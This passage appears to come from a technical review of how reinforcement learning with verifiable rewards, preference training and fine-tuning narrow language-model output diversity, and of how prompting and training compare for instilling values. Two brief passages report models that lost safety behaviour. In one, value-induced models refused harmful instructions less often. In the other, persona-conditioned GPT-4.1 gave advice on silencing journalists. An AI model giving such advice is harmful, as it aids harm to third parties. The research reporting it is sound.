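Most research on RLVR measures variety indirectly, by how many problems a model can solve if it gets many tries. The measure is called pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Averaging over a set of problems gives the model's score. A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@256, as in this invented example with two problems:

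| | Problem A, one try | Problem B, one try | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Before training, the model could solve both problems given enough tries. Training made it reliable on A but eliminated its rare successes on B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better than their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems when given one try. With more tries, the base models caught up and overtook them, in mathematics usually after tens or hundreds of tries. With 128 tries, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the Minerva mathematics problems than its RLVR version. *Reinforcement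 Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports the same pattern in two smaller Qwen models.

Yue and colleagues also followed one model during training. As pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, pass@256 steadily fell. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's helped a little but did not close the gap between them. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

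Some researchers have concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions that its base model could already produce. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove in a simplified setting that such training favours correct solutions that were already likely.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*, because an average can hide problems that a model has newly learned to solve. After unusually long reinforcement learning, one 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 questions that its starting model never had, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Losses were much smaller in the 14-billion-parameter models, one of which gained 16 questions and lost 23. At least on these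 tests, RLVR kept most of what the models could do and added little.

### Objections to the pass@k results

With enough tries, a model can get a numerical answer right by luck. Answers in the American AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that high values of k are therefore misleading, and proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a chosen share of the attempts succeed. The ranking of popular training methods changes on this kind of measure.

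Guessing probably doesn't fully explain the reversal. Yue and colleagues found the same reversal in programming, where passing a set of tests by luck is very hard. They also read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of those problems.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, accepting the decline but attributing it to how developers train. The argument starts from the small number of attempts the training software makes at each problem, often eight. If one of the eight succeeds, the model's success rate is probably around one in eight, and 256 attempts would almost certainly solve the problem. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256, and it continues to concentrate probability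 on the solutions the model already produces most often.

Chen and colleagues' experiments support this. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but it made a larger number unsolvable.

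The losses should fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves, according to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026). If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, eight attempts will all fail about 85% of the time. Training may then settle on a wrong approach before the model produces a correct one to reward.

Two other results show that RLVR can extend the range of problems a model solves under some conditions. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that handles images and text never solved the longer mazes in up to 512 tries, but solved some of them after RLVR. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined RLVR with a small number of teacher solutions to the hardest problems. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models,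 while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The models were unlikely to find the teacher's solutions by themselves, so this only partly answers Yue and colleagues. Together with the overtraining experiments, their result suggests that the decline comes from common training recipes and is not an unavoidable result of rewarding correct answers.

### Solving more problems with less varied answers

SFT seems to maintain or improve pass@k at high k in these studies, although Olmo 3 lost most of its diversity during SFT. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tried. Wu and colleagues trained one base model on the same set of problems with either SFT or RLVR. SFT maintained or increased the number of problems solved in 256 tries on all six benchmarks, while RLVR reduced it on four. On Minerva, the RLVR model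 solved more problems with one try (41% versus 36%), but the SFT model solved more with 256 (67% versus 55%).

Pass@k can rise while embedding distance falls, because training on a teacher's solutions can help a model solve new problems while making all its solutions look alike. On the geometry problems, Olmo 3 Think's SFT removed 46% of the base model's diversity, yet the share of problems solved within 16 tries rose from 50% to about 60%.

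The measures can also diverge in the other direction. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's diversity in Olmo 3, but 16 tries are too few to reveal a decline that usually appears only after tens or hundreds of tries. Pass@k can't be used for hobby suggestions or political questions, because no program can mark an answer correct, so developers have to measure the variety of those answers directly.

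## Why stronger preference training narrows outputs

RLHF and DPO have the same mathematical goal, which is to get high rewards while keeping the model close to the reference model. RLVR often has this goal too, but a program supplies the rewards instead of human raters. The output probabilities that best meet this goal are usually much more concentrated than the preferences of the people who supplied the training data, so a model can lose variety even when its training works as designed.

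### The objective and its optimum

For a single prompt, let p(y) be the trained model's probability of giving answer y, ref(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

J = Σ p(y) r(y) − β × KL(p ‖ ref)

The first part is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the two models differ:

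KL(p ‖ ref) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / ref(y))

The divergence is zero if the models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, finds the optimum with a short proof. It starts from a third set of probabilities:

t(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β × (log t(y) − log ref(y) + log Z). Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels the reference terms and leaves:

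J = β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ t)

Training cannot change the first term, and the divergence falls to its minimum of zero only when p equals t, so J is largest there. The ideal trained model therefore gives each answer its reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

For any two answers A and B, Z cancels:

t(A)/t(B) = ref(A)/ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Halving β squares the factor by which training favours the better answer. DPO has the same optimum but uses this formula in reverse. It calculates the reward gap between two answers from the trained and reference models' probabilities, and adjusts the trained model until these gaps fit the raters' choices.

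### How a narrow majority takes over

Developers usually turn raters' choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the share of people who prefer A to B depends only on the reward gap:

share = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Rearranging gives a gap of log(share / (1 − share)). Suppose the reference model is equally likely to suggest gardening or a choir, and 60% of raters prefer gardening. The gap is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the ideal trained model is 1.5^(1/β) times as likely to suggest gardening as a choir. That ratio is 1.5 at β = 1, 2.25 at β = 0.5 and about 58 at β = 0.1. The table gives the favoured answer's share for this majority and two larger ones.

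| β | 60% prefer it | 80% prefer it | 95% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.9999% | Almost 100% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule for two answers, which applies to both RLHF and DPO:

t(y) ∝ ref(y) × share(y)^(1/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Only β = 1 reproduces the raters' split. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the shares to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.01, an answer favoured by 51% of raters gets 98% of the probability.

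This matters most for questions people disagree about. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the rest are split among three other policies. If the rewards matched these shares and the reference model gave all four policies equal probability, a model trained with a β of 0.1 would recommend a higher minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time.

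Some disagreement between raters is noise, however. In HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, raters disagree with each other 37% of the time, and much of this is probably random error. Amplifying the majority preference improves the model when it filters out such errors, as a vote would, but the formula treats sincere minority views the same way as errors.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the KL penalty, which has two effects controlled by a single coefficient, β. It rewards the model for spreading its probability widely, and it penalises text to which the reference model assigns low probability. Lowering β lets the model move further from the reference model, but it also weakens the incentive for variety, so the narrowing gets worse. They therefore propose a training method that controls the two effects separately.

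### When raters prefer familiar text

Answers can also converge when nobody disagrees about which is more useful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who proposed verbalized sampling, argue that raters tend to favour familiar text, since people find it easier to process and more believable. They call this typicality bias. To model it, they use the reference model's log-probability as a measure of how familiar an answer is:

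r(y) = u(y) + α log ref(y)

Here u(y) is the answer's true usefulness, and α is the strength of the bias. Because exp((α/β) log ref(y)) equals ref(y)^(α/β), the optimum becomes:

t(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

Any positive α raises the reference probabilities to a power above 1. Suppose three equally useful answers have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6. Raising the probabilities to the sixth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 95%, 4% and 0.4%. The model now rarely gives the second and third answers, even though the raters had no reason to reject them.

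To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured typicality as a response's average log-probability per token under a base model. The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 under one base model and 0.65 under another. An increase of two standard deviations in relative typicality raised a response's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

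This is good evidence that the raters preferred typical text, but weaker evidence that they were biased, because typical text may also be clearer, and equally correct responses may differ in usefulness. In a broader check on four preference datasets, base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. That check did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets.

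The estimates also do not justify a power as high as 6 for ordinary answers, because they refer to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 per token is equivalent to about 0.003 for the whole answer, which gives a power of only about 1.03 at β = 0.1. The direction of the effect seems well supported, but its size is uncertain.

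Collecting more preferences would not remove the raters' bias toward conventional text, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out. Even a reward model that predicted the raters' preferences perfectly would reproduce that bias.

### Is the objective designed to collapse?

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude that, with common settings, even unlimited computing power, good data and a perfect training algorithm would often not produce a model with diverse outputs. Diversity loss can therefore be the correct solution to the problem that developers set.

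GX-Chen and colleagues base their argument on the ratio formula above. If two answers start out equally likely, a small reward gap makes one far more likely than the other. With a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

When two answers earn equal rewards, as is normal in RLVR, the reward gap is zero, so they keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. A correct solution that was a thousand times rarer than another stays a thousand times rarer, even if the penalty is weakened.

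When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely. In one small simulation, the more common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a starting log-probability of −4.05, while the rarer answer had a reward of 1 and a starting log-probability of −5.95. The two should be equally likely when β is 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. As predicted, the more common answer dominated at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10. Lowering β can therefore make a rare answer more likely than a common one if the rare answer has a higher reward.

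"Designed to mode collapse" is a fair description when correct answers receive unequal rewards. It is less fair when they receive equal rewards, because the optimum then only removes wrong answers. Dymetman calls the result the filtered model and shows that it is the closest to the reference model among all models that never make a mistake. If the reference model used five ways to prove a theorem, the filtered model would still use all five in the same proportions.

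Real training can narrow answers much more than this. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number. Most gave only 1, which the model already produced more often before training. Equal rewards never favour the rarer answer, so the optimum cannot explain the runs that gave only 2, and something in the training process must have added to the narrowing.

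### Forward and reverse KL

One possible explanation is the direction of the KL divergence that training uses to compare the model's distribution, p, with its target, t. KL divergence is not symmetric. Reverse KL, KL(p ‖ t), averages over the model's answers, so it penalises answers that are rare under the target. Forward KL, KL(t ‖ p), averages over the target's answers, so it penalises the model for leaving any of them out.

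In this invented example, the target gives two good hobby suggestions and a little nonsense:

| Model | Gardening | Choir | Nonsense | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the target | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Always gardening | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.70 | Infinite |
| One third each | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.91 | 0.36 |

If a model could not match the target and the last two options were the only alternatives, minimising reverse KL would lead to the one that writes only about gardening, while minimising forward KL would lead to the one that produces nonsense. Researchers therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

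Reward training with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL to t, as derived above. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why RLVR loses diversity, even though its target may be diverse. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, and think the target matters far more than the direction of the KL. A model that can represent the target exactly can reach zero KL in both directions, as in the first row of the table, and they consider language models flexible enough to come close.

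They also warn against swapping the KL penalty for its forward version, KL(ref ‖ p), in the hope of covering more answers. This changes the target to:

t(y) = β × ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. As β falls, Λ gets closer to the highest reward and the best answer takes up more and more of the probability. Answers with equal rewards still have the same probability ratio as in the reference model. Despite the similar names, using a forward KL penalty is not the same as minimising the forward KL to a good target.

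Dymetman gives an example in which direction does matter. A tiny model writes three-digit sequences from the digits 0, 1 and 2, and the nine sequences whose first and last digits match are correct. Each digit the model generates depends only on the previous one, so the easiest way to produce a correct sequence is to repeat the same digit. At β = 0.2, 97% of the trained model's outputs were 000, 111 or 222, though the filtered model would give the other six correct sequences about half the time. At β = 0.1, 97% of the trained model's outputs were 000.

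Another model with the same limitation could have come much closer to the filtered model, but it would have made more mistakes. With a small β, the training objective depends almost entirely on correctness, so training never produced that model. Language models are far less limited than this toy model, but always giving one correct answer is still easier to learn than giving hundreds in the right proportions. Dymetman also found that a toy model able to represent the ideal solution collapsed at a small β because of the path training took. Both sides therefore seem partly right, since the target sets the best possible outcome but training can end with a narrower one.

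### Why common solutions gain more in reasoning training

Gai and colleagues identify two biases in RLVR that favor solutions that are already common. Selection bias arises because training can reward only the solutions the model samples. Suppose a model solves a problem with method A 30% of the time and method B 3% of the time, and otherwise fails. In eight attempts, A has about a 94% chance of appearing at least once, and B about 22%. If B never appears, it earns no reward, even though it solves the problem.

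Reinforcement bias means that each correct solution would gain probability in proportion to what it already had, even if the software rewarded all of them. In the example, removing all the failures would raise A by 61 percentage points, from 30% to about 91%, but B by only 6, from 3% to about 9%.

The ratio of A to B is still ten to one, as the formula for equal rewards requires. Reinforcement bias alone leaves the mix of correct solutions unchanged, while selection bias changes it. More attempts per problem should reduce selection bias.

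A third effect comes from the way probabilities change step by step. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simplified model that chooses directly among final answers and learns only from rewards. Each answer's advantage, a, is its reward minus the current average reward. The ratio between two answers then changes at this rate:

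rate of change of log(p(A)/p(B)) = p(A) × a(A) − p(B) × a(B)

If answers A and B are both correct and have probabilities of 30% and 20%, while all other answers are wrong, the average reward is 0.5 and both advantages are 0.5. The terms are 0.15 (0.3 × 0.5) for A and 0.10 (0.2 × 0.5) for B, so A's probability rises more than B's although both earn the same reward. That higher probability then makes A's next increase larger. A small random lead for the rarer answer early in training could grow in the same way, which may be how some of the Qwen runs settled on 2.

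A KL penalty pulls the two answers back toward their original ratio, so when one is used, Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable under this objective seems too strong. The drift also slows as wrong answers disappear, because every advantage approaches zero. But the drift explains why training with a weak penalty may lose variety that the optimum would keep.

### Why SFT narrows by a different route

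*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that SFT minimises the forward KL divergence from the example answers to the model. This objective is lowest when the model matches the distribution of those answers, and the penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for any of them approaches zero. SFT also has no reward to amplify, so varied examples should produce varied outputs.

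Most SFT datasets contain only one answer to each prompt. A model that fit this data perfectly would give that answer a probability of 100%, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* A real model learns from many similar prompts, which weakens this effect. If ten retirees ask for a hobby in slightly different words and the examples suggest ten different hobbies, the model may learn to vary its suggestions, but it will not if it sees the examples so often that it memorises them.

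SFT can also increase diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that a model's outputs can start out less or more varied than the target data, and that SFT can bring them closer to it in both cases. This is consistent with Olmo 3 Instruct, whose answers became more varied after SFT on a new set of examples.

"Mass-covering" SFT can make a model forget more than "mode-seeking" reinforcement learning does. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that SFT can take probability away from a model's old answers to cover new ones. Reinforcement learning works on answers the model already gives, so it can shift some of them and leave the rest alone.

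### Where practice departs from the theory

Training starts at the reference model and moves toward the optimum but rarely reaches it, so stopping early produces a model somewhere between the two. Dierking and colleagues therefore treat extra training steps and a weaker KL penalty as two ways of increasing the same pressure. A β that would in theory give one answer 98% of the probability may give it much less in a short training run.

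GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen chat model on real user requests with two standard reinforcement learning methods. The average reward rose from 10.9 to about 15, but the average number of meaningfully different answers to a creative prompt fell only from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other, and both changes are smaller than the margin of error. Embedding diversity fell by about an eighth. The model may already have lost variety in its earlier alignment, but it did not come close to collapsing onto one answer.

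A learned reward model also seldom gives two different answers exactly the same score, so one scores higher even when people have no preference between them. If an error adds 0.1 to one answer's reward, that answer becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to the others at β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. The language model can then converge on an answer that no majority of raters preferred.

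Some developers, including Olmo 3's, drop the KL penalty from RLVR. With no penalty (β = 0) and a reward that depends only on whether the answer is correct, the objective no longer has a single best solution. As Dymetman points out, always giving the same correct answer scores as well as giving a hundred different ones, so the outcome depends on the path that training takes. Experiments by Yue and colleagues showed that restoring a small penalty does not reliably fix this.

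### Choosing β

A value of β from another project is a poor guide because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward changes the optimum in the same way as halving β. Notation also differs, and Dierking and colleagues, for example, use β for the inverse, so their larger values mean a weaker penalty.

When the reward is 1 for answers that pass a check and 0 for the rest, Dymetman suggests choosing the share of answers that should pass and calculating β from it. The ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds of passing by exp(1/β). Suppose half of the reference model's answers show the value a developer wants, and the goal is 90%. The odds must rise from 1 to 9, which requires a β of about 0.46. If only 10% of the reference model's answers show the value, the odds must rise 81-fold, which requires a β of about 0.23. The developer can estimate the starting share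 by checking a batch of the reference model's answers.

Preference data has no such formula, because a single β applies to every difference the raters noticed. In the earlier table, suppose 95% of raters prefer an honest answer to an invented fact, and 60% prefer gardening to choirs. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 nearly eliminates the invented fact but raises gardening only to 69%. Lowering it further to 0.1 barely improves honesty but makes gardening the suggestion 98% of the time. A moderate β may be enough for a value that most raters agree on. The exact β will differ in practice, so a developer would have to train with several settings, save copies along the way, and measure how well each copy's answers reflect the value and how diverse they are.

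## Instilling a value by prompt or by training

A developer who wants an honest assistant could write a sentence about honesty in the system prompt instead of training the model and searching for the right β. Few experiments compare prompting and training directly, and fewer also measure how varied the outputs are. The broadest, by Arora and colleagues, covers 15 values and eight models.

### How often each method produced the value

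Arora and colleagues used base, SFT and instruct versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, and base and instruct versions of Mistral Nemo, all with between 8 and 13 billion parameters. They compared each original model with versions that had a system prompt explicitly asking for the value, DPO training toward it, or both.

In the main experiment, training went through the pairs five times with a β of 0.1, the default in popular training software.

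Each model then responded to 6,360 writing requests about political issues, such as a request for an essay on cryptocurrency regulation. The requests combined 212 issues with ten templates and three framings (positive, negative and neutral). A small Mistral model listed the values each response expressed. The table shows the percentage of responses that expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values.

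| Model | None | Prompt | Train | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| OLMo 2 base | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
| Mistral base | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1 SFT | 3.0 | 33.8 | 4.1 | 38.2 |
| OLMo 2 SFT | 2.8 | 25.5 | 4.1 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
| Mistral Instruct | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

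Prompting had almost no effect on the base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, but it worked well on the aligned models. Training alone had a visible effect only on the base models. It raised the aligned models' rates by less than two percentage points.

Combining the system prompt with DPO training gave the highest rate for every model. In the Llama base model, the combination produced the value in 27.4% of responses, far more than the sum of the two methods' separate effects. DPO on assistant replies had probably also taught the base models to follow a system prompt.

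The measure may favour prompting, because the system prompt asked for explicit expression and political essays give models few chances to express some values. For example, a model trained toward honesty might admit uncertainty more often when a user asks when something happened, but a test made of essays and raps would not detect this. Inducing honesty did raise the instruct models' scores on TruthfulQA.

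The averages also hide large differences between values. With both methods, empathy appeared in 71% of responses, justice in 50%, curiosity in 14% and engagement in 2%. The amount of data does not explain this, since the justice set had 3,590 pairs and the curiosity set more than four times as many.

### Side effects

Models that expressed an induced value often expressed related ones too. Creativity appeared with innovation, honesty with respect and transparency, and justice with fairness. When Arora and colleagues tried to induce deception, the aligned models did not adopt it, and the most common values in the responses were transparency and accountability.

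On 500 harmful instructions, models induced toward empathy, honesty or legality refused more often than the originals, and models induced toward violence or deception refused less often. Inducing creativity reduced refusals more than inducing violence or deception did, which is relevant to developers of story-writing tools.

In a separate test of human-like language, instilling any of the 15 values made the models more empathetic and validating. This could reduce across-input diversity, whichever value the developer chose. For example, an assistant's replies become more alike if it begins each one by telling the user that their feelings make sense.

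Arora and colleagues measured refusals and human-like language with training and prompting combined, so their results don't separate the effects of the two methods. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed.

### Counting the values that remain

In an appendix, Arora and colleagues counted how many different values each model expressed across its responses. A system prompt lowered the count for all eight models. Training changed it little, raising it slightly for aligned models and more for base models. When the two methods were combined, aligned models expressed about as few values as with the prompt alone, while base models expressed more. They conclude that inducing a value reduces diversity when done by prompt and increases it when done by training.

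This may not be a strong reason to train, because the same count ranks the original base models as the least diverse and the instruct models as the most diverse, the reverse of nearly every other comparison. Peeperkorn and colleagues, for example, found that instruct models' stories varied significantly less than base models' on two versions of the Vendi score and a third metric.

The ranking makes sense because the count covers answers to different prompts, so it measures across-input diversity, and it includes only values that the labelling model could name. Suppose a base model continues a request for an essay with three more essay requests, and continues the next request with a website's menu. The texts are very different, but neither expresses a value, so neither adds to the count. An instruct model might write every essay in the same five-paragraph form and still mention fairness when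 the topic is tax and privacy when the topic is surveillance. Its count would be higher even if it gave the same essay each time someone repeated a request.

The increase after training base models probably has the same explanation. DPO on assistant replies taught them to write more like assistants, whose replies contain more nameable values. This change is useful, but it does not mean that training widened the range of views a user would see.

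The chat format also complicates the comparison. Arora and colleagues used the chat template for the trained base models but not for the base models they only prompted, and the experiments on chat templates show that format alone can affect variety.

The count is also unreliable. The labelling model described values in its own words, so near-synonyms could count as different values. A value that appeared once in 6,360 responses would add as much to the count as one that appeared a thousand times. An effective number of values, weighted by how often each appeared, would be more informative.

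For the aligned models, the main problem is that the two methods instilled the value to very different degrees. The target value appeared in 2.7% of OLMo 2 Instruct's responses originally, 3.9% after training, and 53.8% with the prompt. Training changed the model so little that it would hardly be expected to reduce the diversity of its outputs.

The combined method's results fit this explanation, because the value appeared often and the count was low. They fit equally well if a system prompt narrows the output no matter how strongly it instils the value. Arora and colleagues' four conditions cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

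### Comparing methods at equal strength

A fair test would adjust both methods until the value appeared equally often, and only then compare diversity. These invented results show how much the choice of settings can matter:

| Method | Answers showing the value | Different ideas in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prompt | 55% | 4.0 |
| Mild prompt | 30% | 5.2 |
| Training, β = 0.1 | 5% | 6.0 |
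| Training, β = 0.01 | 30% | 4.6 |

A developer who compared the strong prompt with training at the default β would conclude that training preserves more ideas. But at 30%, where the two methods are equally strong, the prompt preserves more. Real results could favor either method, but a developer could not tell which from a comparison at unequal strength.

Lowering β is one way to strengthen training. Arora and colleagues tried four settings of β with the system prompt in place and averaged the rates over all eight models. The table shows some of the values.

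| Value | β = 0.9 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 57% | 63% | 71% | 69% |
| Fairness | 39% | 43% | 47% | 82% |
| Honesty | 16% | 19% | 25% | 59% |
| Creativity | 10% | 13% | 22% | 51% |
| Curiosity | 8% | 10% | 14% | 25% |
| Deception | 9% | 9% | 9% | 6% |

Most of the increase came between a β of 0.1 and 0.01. According to the theory of preference training, a narrow majority among raters also starts to dominate in that range, so the setting that makes training strong enough for a fair comparison is also the one most likely to reduce variety. The rates for single values are better for comparing settings than as exact levels, because at a β of 0.1 they average about 21% over all 15 values, while the earlier table implies about 34% for what should be the same quantity. They also all include the system prompt, so they do not show the effect of training alone.

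β is not the only thing that determines strength. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, also used DPO with LoRA and a β of 0.1, but their training changed aligned models' manner unmistakably. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, such as a humorous or a loving assistant. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the statements and answered in character, which supplied the preferred answers. The rejected answers came from the model in training, which answered the same prompts without the statements.

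This probably gives a much clearer signal than existing preference pairs, whose two answers may differ in length, accuracy and tone as well as honesty. Maiya and colleagues also trained larger adapters than Arora and colleagues, and added a round of SFT on 12,000 transcripts that the model had generated in character. The weak effect of training in Arora and colleagues' aligned models therefore reflects their recipe and is little evidence about training in general.

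How well training works also depends on its length and on the model family. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instil moderate caution about money in two Gemma and two Qwen models. A moderately cautious model would take a guaranteed $40 over a coin flip for $100, but would take a 75% chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5. All four models readily adopted this character when prompted. After training, the Gemma models roughly matched their prompted versions, but the Qwen models fell well short. The Gemma models changed little during the first few million tokens of training and then improved sharply, so a researcher who stopped early would have underestimated the method.

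Their training method could also be used to compare how prompting and training affect diversity. The model in training writes responses, and a frozen copy with the character description in its system prompt assigns a probability to each token. Training then reduces the reverse KL divergence between the two. If it succeeds, the prompted and trained models show the same character at similar strength. Dhoot and colleagues measured choices between gambles, but someone could give both Gemma versions open-ended prompts and count the different ideas in their answers.

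Whether two methods look equally strong can also depend on which question researchers ask the model. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 play characters such as Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, using a system prompt, examples in the prompt or fine-tuning. When they asked the model who it was, it gave nearly the same answer under every method. When they asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in its prompt refused, while the fine-tuned and system-prompted versions gave advice.

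The same system prompt can also have a much stronger effect on one model than on another. With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model adopted a character. Most of these scores come from only eight samples per question, and they don't measure output diversity or ordinary values such as honesty. Still, they are a reason to use several kinds of question to check whether a model has adopted a value before comparing methods of instilling it.

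### Value directions inside the model

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) came closer to a comparison at equal strength by working with a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to these activations while the model writes, which can push its output in a particular direction.

Han and colleagues used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values, which include security, achievement and benevolence. They compared two ways a model can express one of these values. Intrinsic expression occurs without instruction and reflects what the model learned in training. Prompted expression occurs when the model is instructed in a system prompt to prioritise the value.

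They extracted a direction for each kind of expression in three steps:

1. The model answered a collection of 26,334 real user queries without a system prompt, and again with one that named and defined the value.
2. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response expressed the value.
3. In each condition, the researchers averaged the activations of the responses that expressed the value and subtracted the average for those that did not.

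The direction, v, for one value in one condition is therefore:

v = mean activation (value expressed) − mean activation (value not expressed)

To steer the model, they replaced each activation a with a + c × v, where c sets the strength. For their main model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, they chose c = 4 because stronger steering damaged its general knowledge too much.

The intrinsic and prompted directions for the same value overlapped, and more of the model's neurons contributed to both directions than to only one. In the shared components, the ten values formed roughly the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts, with similar values near each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Intrinsic and prompted expression evidently draw on much of the same knowledge about values.

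To study the differences, Han and colleagues removed from each direction the part that pointed along the other. They tested the full and reduced directions in five languages on a standard values questionnaire with a six-point scale. The full intrinsic direction raised scores by 1.74 points and the full prompted direction by 2.21. Without the overlap, the gains fell to 0.47 and 1.62, so the prompted direction kept far more of its effect.

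In free-form answers, the two full directions were almost equally strong, with gains of 0.98 and 1.04 on a ten-point scale. These gains were much closer together than the value rates, which were 4% and 54%.

Han and colleagues then measured the diversity of the steered model's responses to dilemmas, such as whether a manager should ask a struggling employee to work overtime. Entropy here measures how evenly the responses use different two-token sequences.

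| Steering direction | Distinct 2-grams | EAD, 2-grams | Entropy, 2-grams | Embedding variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 0.362 | 0.298 | 12.74 | 0.563 |
| Prompted | 0.342 | 0.298 | 12.19 | 0.549 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | 0.402 | 0.345 | 13.13 | 0.568 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | 0.203 | 0.182 | 12.46 | 0.555 |

With the full directions, intrinsic steering gave slightly more varied responses than prompted steering on three of these four measures, and equally varied ones on EAD, which adjusts for length. Removing the overlap between the directions made the gap large, but mainly in wording. Prompted steering then repeated far more phrases than intrinsic steering, while its responses varied only about 2% less in meaning.

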